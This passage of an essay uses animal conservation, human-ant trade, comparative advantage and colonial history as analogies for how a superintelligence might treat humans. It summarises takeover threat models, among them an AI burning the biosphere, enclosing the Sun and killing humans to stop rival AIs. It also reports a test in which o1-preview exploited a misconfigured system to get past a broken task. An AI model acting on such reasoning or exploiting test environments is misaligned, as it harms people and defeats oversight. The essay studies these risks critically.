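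Many of these species died out without anyone wanting to kill them. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Lake Pețea, a warm lake in Romania. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014, and the last captive snail died in 2016 after attempts to breed the species failed. This is one of the closest real cases to Hawking's anthill, except that some people did care about the snail.

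Humans' closest relatives are the other great apes, and every one of those species is endangered or critically endangered. There are only a little over 1,000 mountain gorillas, even after decades of protection.

Conservation sometimes works. The green sea turtle has moved from "endangered" to "least concern". The Wildlife Society's *Half of world's bird species in decline* credits this partly to people protecting its nests. Fräßdorf describes how the numbat, a small Australian marsupial, grew from about 300 animals in the late 1970s to between 2,000 and 3,000 now. Conservationists bred numbats at Perth Zoo, set up reserves that predators can't enter, and controlled the foxes and feral cats that ate them. But numbats occupy about 0.04% of their original range and would probably decline again if people stopped controlling the cats.

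### Which animals people care about

In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) tested which species people feel for by showing volunteers pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including humans, chimpanzees, ticks and oak trees. Some volunteers picked the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and others picked the one whose life they would save first. The researchers excluded non-Europeans, minors and people who answered inconsistently, which left 2,347 volunteers.

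The longer ago a species' ancestors separated from ours, the less often people chose it. On the empathy question, the most popular species won 91% of its pairings and the least popular won 12%. People ranked species in much the same order when choosing whose life to save, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87. Both scores fell until the separation reached roughly 600 million years, after which greater distance made no clear difference.

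Miralles and colleagues suggest that people respond to outward features they share with an animal, such as a recognisable head. Relatedness did not explain every choice. The tick did far worse on the life-saving question than its relatedness to humans would predict, perhaps because it is a parasite. The great white shark did rather well, although it is also dangerous.

The survey measures sympathy, not what people would give up for an animal, because participants only had to click on photographs. It also left out domestic species. Our close relatives tend to be intelligent as well as similar to us in appearance, so the results can't separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of resemblance.

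Other research suggests that people care more about an animal's capacity to feel than its capacity to think. According to *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, people's distress at having to harm a character is more closely related to how much they believe it can feel than to how well they believe it can plan and act. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies, with 472 people in total, in which participants judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it. For human victims, that difference shrank or reversed. Participants' beliefs about the victims' minds explained part of this, but participants also objected to human deaths more strongly than those beliefs could account for. Myers and colleagues call this unexplained part speciesism, meaning giving a being's interests less weight because of its species.

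### Clever animals that people eat

People give weight to an animal's intelligence when they have no personal stake in the outcome. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, asked 59 Americans to imagine scientists on another planet who were deciding whether to hunt and eat an unfamiliar animal, the "trablan". Of those told that trablans were clever, 93.5% voted to leave them alone, compared with 60.7% of those told they were stupid.

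Piazza and Loughnan then described an animal to 143 British people who ate pork. Some read that it was cleverer than a dog and others that it was less clever. The animal was a pig, a tapir or a trablan, and in each version the researchers changed only its name. Participants rated how bad and guilty they would feel about eating it and about its mistreatment, and how wrong it was to eat it. The ratings averaged as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100:

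| Animal | Described as less clever | Described as clever | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Tapir | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Trablan | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |

Piazza and Loughnan conclude that intelligence did not affect judgements of pigs, because chance could explain a nine-point rise. But chance could also explain the differences between the three rises (p = 0.32, above the usual threshold of 0.05), so the study doesn't show that intelligence counts for less in pigs than in other animals.

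Their third study has better statistical support. All 117 participants read about pigs, but some gave their own opinion and others predicted the opinion of "John", whose favourite food is bacon. Learning that pigs were clever raised John's predicted concern from 29 to 60, but participants' own concern only from 33 to 43. The difference between the two increases was statistically significant (p = 0.018), and the pattern appeared again when the researchers combined data from two earlier studies. But John eats pigs too, so the result may partly show that people overestimate how readily others change their minds.

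People also adjust their beliefs about an animal's mind to suit what they do with the animal. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reviews research in which people attributed less of a mind to animals going to slaughter than to animals going to pasture.

This evidence weakens one hopeful reply to Hawking, that humans are nothing like ants because we have language, science and art. Human intelligence might impress an AI with nothing to gain from harming us. But an animal's intelligence seems to protect it least when people want something from it. The psychologists explain this by people's wish to avoid guilt, and an AI might have no guilt to avoid. It could then judge humans more fairly than people who eat pork judge pigs, or it might never consider how it should treat us.

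### Land, money and charm

Popularity often does little to protect animals when people want their land. Livestock take up 26% of the world's land, and farmers grow feed for them on a third of all arable land, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. Pasture covers 70% of the deforested part of the Amazon.

*Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the larger mammals that probably once lived at 73 sites in this dry tropical forest in Brazil with those that live there now. Their average combined weight per site had dropped from 390 kilograms to 90. Large species had declined most, even though people tend to prefer large animals. The sites with the most mammals left were in protected areas.

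*Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* reports how wildlife in Zambia varied with settlement and funding. Wild hoofed mammals averaged 268 kilograms per square kilometre in areas where people had settled and 1,755 where they hadn't. The average was 1,592 in areas with support from private investors or charities and 233 in areas without it. Neither comparison proves a cause, since donors, for example, may choose places that still have plenty of wildlife. But the differences are so large that both land use and money probably matter.

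Affection influences conservation funding. Miralles and colleagues note that conservation efforts favour the groups of animals people already like. Owners also treat dogs with baby-like features more humanely, according to *Why people eat animals*, and people find the same meat less appetising if they know it came from a baby animal.

### Have people become kinder?

The history of how people treat animals is a poor test of whether more intelligent beings are kinder, as some optimists expect, because human intelligence has hardly changed over that history. People with brains much like ours hunted mammoths, founded Jainism, which forbids harming even insects, and invented the battery cage. Treatment of animals has therefore varied widely while intelligence stayed roughly the same. This is a problem equally for Wozniak, who expects intelligence to bring respect, and Eden, who expects it to bring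 indifference.

Animal slaughter has risen continuously for 60 years as the world has grown richer. *Meat consumption crossroads*, from the investment newsletter robeco, claims that the number of land animals slaughtered per person has levelled off at about 10.5 a year since 2019, with rises in middle-income countries offsetting changes in rich and poor ones. Newer data from Faunalytics cast doubt on this, because slaughter grew by about 1.85% in 2024 while the human population grew by 0.87%.

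The number of cows slaughtered in Europe has fallen significantly, but chicken slaughter per person is rising almost everywhere outside Africa. It takes well over a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow, so a person who gives up beef for chicken, perhaps for their health or the climate, will cause many more animals to die. The fall in cow slaughter is therefore not necessarily a sign of moral progress.

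Charles Darwin called sympathy for other species "one of the latest moral acquisitions" and predicted that knowledge and example would spread it from a few people to the young and then to the public (quoted in *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond*). Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, similarly writes that people often feel more compassion once they learn about the intelligence of octopuses or the parental care of fish.

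But most of Ragusa's readers will neither make money from octopuses nor eat them. In an unpublished study of 120 people that Piazza and Loughnan describe, those more committed to eating meat were less interested in reading about the intelligence of pigs (a correlation of −0.28), but their commitment was almost unrelated to their interest in the intelligence of dogs. Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* reports an experiment about cows in which adults, but not children, expected information to sway someone else even though it had not changed their own judgement. This may be because people learn, as they grow up, to keep what they know from changing their habits.

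Legal reforms are better evidence for optimists. Britain passed an act against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens in 2012. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health decided to stop supporting invasive research on chimpanzees. Many people are also vegetarian for moral reasons, although they are a small minority in most countries. But most welfare laws regulate how people keep and kill farm animals without limiting how many they kill.

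So concern for animals has widened while people have harmed more of them than ever. People can cite the laws to argue that humans grow kinder, or the slaughter figures to argue the opposite. The slaughter figures are more relevant to predicting what happens to the weaker party, because animals gain little from people's sympathy if people go on eating them.

### Harm as a by-product

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple explanation for much of this, in which cruelty plays little part. It argues that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being useful, because people want cheap meat and the cheapest way of producing it makes the animals suffer. Many people now want to preserve wild species, but species still die out where sparing them is costly.

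The essay's conclusion about AI is fairly hopeful. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, and so no reason to build anything like a factory farm for them. Keeping humanity alive would take a tiny share of its resources, so it would do so if it cared about humans even slightly. People would then live well but permanently lack power over most of the universe.

Readers of the essay objected that humans would die out, quickly or slowly, if the AI valued them even a little less than whatever else it could do with the same matter and energy. One commenter added that an AI might want humans to survive, but not enough to act. Another replied that people do spend some of their resources on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty for humans.

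The animal record fits the essay's explanation reasonably well, but whales are an exception. They were useful and wild, and people hunted them until few were left instead of farming them. Useful animals do better, at least in numbers, when somebody owns them and can breed them. If nobody owns them, each hunter has a reason to take them before someone else does. The essay's argument therefore depends on the AIs coordinating with one another, which the essay assumes.

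The numbat's survival supports the essay, but it is a less comforting example. Enough people cared about numbats to save the species, but only on 1/2,500 of the land it used to occupy.

### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

A more optimistic argument starts from mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, which people leave out when they talk about pigs and gorillas. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists think that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and that the wolves keep other predators away. People also have a mutualistic relationship with honeybees, which they protect partly for pollination despite being vastly more powerful.

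In other cases the two sides avoid each other. Jellyfish sting swimmers, and people could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Most often the stronger side simply ignores the weaker one. Few people have ever thought about a particular species of plankton. The stronger side has wiped out the weaker in only a small share of all relationships between species, so perhaps AI and humans would also settle into a relationship that humans could survive.

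The decline of wild mammals since 1850 is evidence against another claim by supporters of this view, that greater power does not change the odds because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction. Wild mammals lost most of their total weight because people acquired better ships and harpoons and many more people needed land, not because people had come to dislike them. As the stronger side does more, it is more likely to affect creatures it had previously ignored.

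The count of relationships also uses a poor reference class, because it includes thousands of species that live where humans have never wanted to build anything. Humans live on the surface of a planet with metal, water and sunlight, all of which an AI might want, so deep-ocean plankton are a poor guide to how an AI would treat humans unless it goes elsewhere.

Each of the friendlier relationships also depends on conditions that can end. Mutual benefit, like the position of Stock's servants, lasts only until one side can get the same service more cheaply. It also requires a way to make the exchange, and people don't trade with ants partly because they have none. Avoidance lasts while fighting is worse than keeping away. Indifference is harmless only while the two sides want different things, and it didn't harm the snails of Lake Pețea until people needed the water.

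### What would have to match?

Bartha's test, applied to each category of animal in turn, gives a different condition for each:

| Animals | Why humans treat them this way | What would have to hold for AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | People enjoy their company and can afford to keep them | AI values having humans around, and goes on doing so |
| Livestock | People want their meat, milk or eggs and can breed them | Humans supply something AI can't get more cheaply elsewhere |
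| Laboratory animals | Their bodies can stand in for human ones | AI needs to experiment on humans to learn something |
| Pests | They damage things people value, and killing them is cheap | Humans obstruct AI's plans, and removing them is cheap |
| Wildlife that loses its habitat | People want the same land or water and won't pay enough to spare it | AI wants what humans live on and gives their welfare too little weight |
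| Protected wildlife | Enough people care to pay for it and to restrain others | AI cares enough to pay, and no other AI undoes the work |
| Wildlife left alone | It has nothing people want | AI gets its resources somewhere else |

Factory farming accounts for most of the animals in the record and has the most emotional force, but it is probably the least likely model for how a superintelligence would treat humans. Humans are slow to raise and need a lot of food, and a being that could build its own machines would have little reason to farm them. Habitat loss requires fewer assumptions, only that an AI wants land or energy on Earth and cares too little about humans to leave them enough. Treating humans like pets or a protected species would require the AI to care about them, and the human record shows only that affection and conservation are possible in a species that evolved to raise helpless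 young and recognise faces.

An animal's category can also change. Horses pulled ploughs and carriages for thousands of years and were indispensable until engines replaced them. Most countries then kept far fewer. People once hunted whales for oil, and most governments now protect them, but this protection came only after hunters had killed most of them. Anyone using animals to predict how AI would treat humans therefore has to specify which stage they mean.

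## Why do humans not trade with ants, and does the reason apply to AI?

People who hope that humans could live alongside a superintelligence sometimes suggest that it would trade with them. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that this is mainly because humans can't communicate with ants, rather than because ants have nothing useful to offer, as most people assume.

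People who point out that humans don't trade with ants seem to mean that humans are so much bigger, cleverer and stronger that ants have nothing to offer, and that people could take anything ants did have. Grace thinks this treats trade as a swap of objects with fixed values. Objects can be stolen, but most of what ants could offer is work. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry glue to a crack or detect smoke inside a wall. They could also leave a kitchen before its owner bothers to kill them. People can get almost none of this by force, and at best can kill the ants and take their soil and a few crumbs.

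Grace then estimates whether ants could live on what their work is worth. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. Foraging ants usually also collect food for the rest of the colony, so she raises the offer to $5. She bases their output on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the floor of a small cafeteria collects less than one crumbled bread roll a day, or about 50 grams, so the colony could keep it clean for $5. She quotes an American rate of $35 an hour for light cleaning, so $5 would buy less than nine minutes of a person's time.

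The figures are guesses, and they aren't quite consistent. A colony living only on 70 grams of meat a day would have about 35,000 ants, not a million. This helps Grace's case, because feeding 35,000 ants would cost only about ten cents a day. Sweeping floors is also one of the jobs where ants have the smallest advantage. Cleaning the inside of a pipe is much harder for a person than sweeping a floor, but probably not much harder for an ant.

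According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts needed for a bargain, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Even so, a very simple message would be enough to start trading. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

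AI systems can communicate with people, so the communication barrier between humans and ants would not exist between AI and humans. In Bartha's terms, Grace has identified what connects the gap in ability to the lack of trade in the source (humans and ants), and that connection is missing from the target (AI and humans). The inference from ants therefore fails, but something else might still prevent AI from trading with humans.

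Grace considers the objection that a superintelligence might think in concepts so far beyond ours that talking to us would seem as hopeless as talking to ants. She replies that useful deals don't need advanced concepts, since "go over there and we won't kill you" would already be valuable. That seems right for simple deals, but some of the jobs on her list are more demanding. An ant could hardly spy for people without some grasp of what to look for, and humans might be unable to do some jobs for an AI for the same reason.

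Grace also concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything people can at some point, whereas people can't do many of the things ants can. Humans may then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. She answers that AI might become very powerful well before then, so humans could keep some niche uses for a while. Even a creature with no skills can be worth dealing with if it understands a request to move. But the stronger party would never give up more for this than it would lose by removing the creature by force, and that loss might be very small.

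### Better trading partners

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), written partly in response to Grace, Nate Soares considers what an AI would do if it were completely indifferent to humans. He starts from Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else", and adds that living things also contain energy. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't redone in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area.

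The Sun has far more energy than Earth, but Soares argues that the AI could use both rather than leave Earth alone. In his view, it would burn the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it required. It could also kill everyone without touching them, by enclosing the Sun in a *Dyson sphere*, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors that would capture its light.

Soares's other reason is that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing humans would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this. But this reason is strongest early on, because an AI far enough ahead of humanity might have little to fear from a superintelligence that humans built later.

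Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with humans once it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". In a footnote he adds that it might prefer a drone that doesn't ask for payment. His argument is compatible with Grace's explanation of why people don't trade with ants, but it points to a difference between the two cases that she mentions only briefly. People can't turn an ant colony into a better pipe cleaner. If they could, being able to talk with the ants would not protect them for long.

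Soares says repeatedly that he is describing a truly indifferent AI. He also believes AI is likely to be indifferent, but he doesn't argue for that here. Whether an AI might care slightly about humans is a separate dispute.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists are more hopeful because of *comparative advantage*, a principle from the 19th-century economist David Ricardo. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

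| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to obtain 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. If Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, they can swap 15 hotdogs for 30 buns. Each then has the 30 hotdogs and 30 buns it wanted, in less time than it would have taken to make them alone. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog leaves both better off.

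Even if Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, the range of prices would stay the same. The two countries would gain nothing from trade only if the ratio of the time needed for one job to the time needed for the other were exactly the same in both. A commenter under *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* makes this point about AI. If a person needs one minute to check a document's spelling and two to choose the colours for a chart, trade with an AI would be pointless only if the AI also took exactly twice as long to choose the colours as to check the spelling.

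The economist Noah Smith makes the best-known version of the hopeful argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that something, perhaps the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AIs, so they will do the most valuable work and leave other jobs for people. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that humans will keep a role because they are limited by time and AI by computing power. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that AI may also do better work, and that few patients would choose a human surgeon over a better artificial one just because the AI was in demand elsewhere.

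Even where the principle holds, it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose the Sylvanians need those 30 hotdogs and 30 buns each week to survive, but can work for only 40 hours. Without trade, they would need 50 hours. Trade reduces this to 45, or to just over 43 at the price that suits them best, so they would still starve.

Humanity can feed itself today, so trade alone would not put it in Sylvania's position. But it could end up there if AIs outbid humans for the land and energy needed to grow food. Smith accepts that his argument has this weakness if AIs and humans compete for the same scarce energy. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* likewise finds that "no iron law of economics" provides enough jobs or keeps pay above a given level, and compares humans with horses after the arrival of the car.

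In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) discusses the comparison with horses because many readers had raised it against his earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. In the earlier post, he argues that humans probably won't share the horses' fate, because AI is far from a perfect substitute for humans, who can specialise and trade with it. He also expects the humans who own AIs to spend their gains on things other humans make. He admits that this is "not a mathematical deduction". His argument also assumes that humans still own the AIs, so it concerns wages in an economy that humans control, whereas Soares asks what happens after they lose control.

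Comparative advantage gives no protection from theft either. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If taking Sylvania's land would save it two, after subtracting the time spent on the war, Freedonia does better by invading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) explains that Ricardo compared trading with being left alone, which assumes that both parties own themselves and are free to refuse. Horses never had that choice, so Ricardo's principle doesn't apply to them and their fate is not a counterexample to it.

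The same post also corrects Yudkowsky's related claim that Ricardo's law doesn't imply Europeans could become wealthier by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The law does imply this, but it doesn't rule out that Europeans could become even wealthier by taking the land.

So the case for trade depends partly on what an AI would lose by using force. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argues that humans would fight back, that an attacker would have to overcome existing laws and norms, and that other AIs would learn not to trust it. The attacker would gain very little, because the atoms in human bodies are easy to find elsewhere. Another commenter replies that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology could release a disease that spread around the world before anyone had symptoms, so nobody would have time to fight. The first commenter answers that people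 would see such technology coming and prepare for it.

I don't expect economic theory to settle this debate. An AI would lose a lot by taking from humans instead of trading with them if many AIs of similar strength develop gradually under rules they all need, but little if it gets far ahead before anyone can react. Even in the first case, humans would be safe only if the rules covered them.

### Asking a billionaire for $77

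Some people also find hope in the size of the solar system, arguing that even a superintelligence that wanted a lot of energy could take nearly all of the Sun's output and still leave Earth its tiny share. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, won't send you an equally small share of his $170 billion fortune just because he is rich. By Yudkowsky's figures, Earth receives 0.0000000454% of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77.18.

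The arithmetic is correct. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres, and Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6.4 million metres. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives about 4.5 parts in ten billion, and that fraction of Arnault's money is $77.

But the figure counts only the light that lands on Earth. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so a plain hole that showed Earth the whole Sun would also let out light that missed Earth. If the shell were halfway between the two, this waste would raise the price to about $920,000. A superintelligence could presumably avoid the waste with mirrors, or by building the shell closer to Earth's orbit. Either way, the light given up would be a minute share of the Sun's output, and neither side of the argument depends on the exact figure.

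Soares's point about burning the biosphere looks weaker on this scale. If burning it released as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, the Sun would produce the same amount in about 0.4 milliseconds. An AI that had already enclosed the Sun would therefore gain almost nothing by burning the forests. It would have more reason to burn them earlier, while energy was still scarce.

Yudkowsky intends the comparison to show only that being able to afford something easily is no reason to buy it. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", so whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. Yudkowsky also calculates that, at about 100 watts per human body, 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, which is a tiny part of the sunlight falling on Earth alone. An AI that cared about humans could therefore keep them alive even in a small solar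 system, but without that care it would have no reason to, however much energy it had.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think humans could buy the sunlight. Someone could sell Arnault an Oreo for $77 only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce something the AI valued more than what it could produce with that sunlight itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did.

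Commenters pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, roughly 0.06% of $170 billion and about 1.3 million times the $77. Someone who predicted that such a rich man would give something to the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that humans would be one possible cause among a vast number. This answers the objection only if humans would be nothing special to the AI.

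Another commenter thought Arnault refuses because too many people could ask him for money. Paying $77 to all eight billion people would cost over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas an AI would be asked to spare only one Earth. In reply, someone imagined a future "GPT-100" explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, all the GPT-99s and GPT-98s would want one too. It adds that humans did little to preserve Neanderthals or chimpanzees, and set aside mostly low-value land for national parks. The best answer to this speech is that humans differ from the other predecessors because they began the whole process, though an AI would still need some reason to reward them for that.

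Others objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. People feel this difference, but an indifferent AI would not, unless it had another reason to respect existing claims, such as a rule it shared with other AIs.

The argument also assumes that some AI would want *all* the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because a company whose AI went off into the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He cites a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into software that failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the answer. This is evidence that training can produce persistence on a set task, but not that it can produce a goal that more energy would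 always serve. An AI would need such a goal to want all the sunlight, though the argument might need only one such AI.

### If ants had aligned humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, asks what ants could have requested that would have turned out well for them if they had somehow been able to align humans with their interests. He doesn't explain how ants could have managed this, and he grants that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He uses ants because people can easily list options that no ant could think of, but can't name any that no human could think of.

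He presents the possibilities as seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans. In the first, humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They are good at these jobs and content with them, but they never study disease, because ants have no concept of it. When an infection kills many ants, the humans carry on as before.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters next to colonies in order to spear them. This resembles the paperclip machine, except that people can foresee the paperclips, whereas the ants could not have foreseen the farms and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

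Conitzer then tries various restrictions:

- Humans may study whatever they like in their free time, but they go on helping the ants only in the old ways. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it.
- Humans may only give the ants information. They learn to tell them where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection.
- Humans may act on what they know, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but developing an antifungal is forbidden.

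In all three cases, many colonies die that humans could have saved, but the ants are no worse off than they would have been without humans. The anteater farms, by contrast, leave ants worse off.

In the sixth memoir, humans protect the ants much more. They treat the Ant Hill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories that work to keep ants on Earth safe from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing Sun. The ants never learn what a planet is. They might have liked to live on one, but that would have meant changing the ant hill. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand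 it would have to be a very different creature.

This limits how much Grace's argument can reassure humans. She is right that a bargain needs few shared concepts. Even the ants in these stories can learn where the food is, but they can't ask for an antifungal because they have no concept of one. Similarly, humans who could talk to a superintelligence might be able to make a deal with it but not know what to ask for.

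How well the comparison with ants applies depends on how far AI surpasses humans. If a superintelligence understood each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, people could still contribute usefully to its decisions. This may be possible because humans have language and can learn new theories, but Conitzer sees little reason to expect it. He notes that people still struggle to understand quantum theory intuitively, a century after physicists developed it. He finds it more realistic that an AI could be vastly better than humans at some things, such as engineering, and still be worse at others. He thinks such systems could be dangerous enough to threaten human survival, and that existing alignment research may be well suited to them.

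Conitzer suggests that aligning an AI that really was to humans as humans are to ants may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every other problem in philosophy. He borrows the term from computer science, where researchers who find that a problem is among the hardest of its kind usually stop looking for a fast, exact solution. They often still find methods that work reasonably well in practice, and Conitzer hopes the same may be possible for alignment.

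## What does the conquest of peoples by better-armed societies show?

People who use colonial history to predict how AI will behave usually cast Europeans as the AI and the peoples they conquered as humanity. One objection, which doesn't arise with animals, is that colonised peoples had the same mental abilities as their conquerors. European governments and settlers often called them backward to justify taking their land, so saying that a "more advanced" civilisation overran a "less advanced" one repeats part of that justification.

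*Ten Thousand Revolutions* (Denning, 2006) argues that differences in technology between peoples don't reflect differences in intelligence. Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Toronto, quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who found it mysterious that Aboriginal Australians, after 40,000 years of near isolation, have the same mathematical ability as Europeans once they receive an education. Denning replies that all living humans have essentially the same intellectual capacity, and that a people without written mathematics uses it for other things. People who are clever enough to develop more complex technology don't always do so. Many groups lived well by hunting and gathering with few tools until political circumstances forced them to change.

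Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) wrote *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* in 2018 for Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. They argue that there is no objective way to judge one society more "advanced" than another, and that a society that excels at one thing, such as long-range signalling, need not be ahead in anything else. We can still compare particular abilities, such as how far a ship can sail or whether armour stops an arrow, without ranking whole societies.

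Colonial history therefore does not support Eden's suggestion that superior beings become more indifferent as the gap in intelligence widens. But it is relevant to another worry, that an AI might not need to be much cleverer than people to take power from them.

### Columbus and the extraterrestrials

Stephen Hawking made the best-known forecast of this kind, though it was about aliens. In a 2010 television documentary he compared a visit from extraterrestrials to Columbus's landing in America, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans". Heussner (2010), in *Stephen Hawking*, also quotes his reasoning that "we only have to look at ourselves" to see how intelligent life might become something we wouldn't want to meet. He imagined the visitors as nomads "looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they could reach", according to National Geographic (2018), and he repeated the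 Columbus comparison in 2016.

Hawking's reason is about intelligent life that evolved, as humans did. For AI he used the anthill comparison instead, and he said that a designed AI could in principle have any drives or goals. If so, Columbus's desire for gold and converts is weak evidence of what an AI would want, and anyone who applies the Columbus comparison to AI has to suggest a different motive.

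Astronomers and their critics have argued for decades about whether colonial history can predict how an unknown intelligence would behave. *Imaginative Cosmos* (Charbonneau, 2021) recounts that NASA began its first search for extraterrestrial intelligence on 12 October 1992, exactly 500 years after Columbus's landing. The project had lost a year's funding after a senator mocked it in 1978. The astronomer Frank Drake defended it by saying that there was no evidence of the New World when Columbus left Spain. Drake compared astronomers to Columbus to raise money for the search, whereas Hawking compared aliens to Columbus, and everyone on Earth to the Native Americans, to warn against attracting attention.

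The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that humans were the only evidence about how technological civilisations behave, and that they had colonised every part of the globe they could. He concluded that if alien civilisations existed, at least one would have colonised the galaxy by now. Charbonneau objects that only some human cultures set out to colonise others. Denning observes that scientists in this field tend to rely on a single historical analogy, whereas an anthropologist would compare many cultures.

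Historians have contributed little to the study of possible contact with aliens. The Conversation's *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide* says that the field's researchers almost all come from science and engineering. Carl Sagan invited the historian William McNeill to a joint American and Soviet conference in 1971, hoping that an expert on contact between cultures could say something about contact with aliens. McNeill was mostly critical. He saw accident and complexity in what the scientists treated as fixed paths to technological civilisation.

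Historians who later advised NASA were more accommodating. According to NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, their group recommended studying past contacts as rough guides rather than precise predictors. It also preferred cases in which ideas passed between cultures to cases in which people met physically, which makes sense if contact would be a radio signal from light years away. AI fits neither type neatly, because it exchanges ideas with people but also runs on machines on Earth and can increasingly act through them.

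### Are such comparisons worse than useless?

Denning later took a harsher view, writing in a chapter of Vakoch's *Astrobiology, History, and Society* (2013) that historical analogies for contact with extraterrestrials may now be "essentially useless or perhaps worse than useless". She contrasts two uses of analogy. Scientists study deserts on Earth to learn how to explore Mars, and can later use spacecraft to check their conclusions. Archaeologists use living hunter-gatherers to interpret 30,000-year-old sites, but most ancient behaviour left no trace, so they often can't check their conclusions.

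The second practice can also harm the people used as the source of an analogy. When modern hunter-gatherers stand in for people of the Stone Age, they start to look like relics due for replacement. Governments have used similar reasoning to justify resettling such groups by force. Denning therefore wants anyone using an analogy to ask how closely the source resembles the target, how well they know the source, and whether the comparison will harm it.

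AI falls somewhere between her two examples. Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but researchers can experiment on existing AI systems, which they can't do with aliens. Someone who reasons from the conquistadors to AI can therefore check at least some of the steps, such as whether current systems deceive people in pursuit of a goal. The comparison may still harm the colonised peoples it draws on, because stories in which conquered peoples stand for a doomed humanity tend to leave out that many of those peoples still exist.

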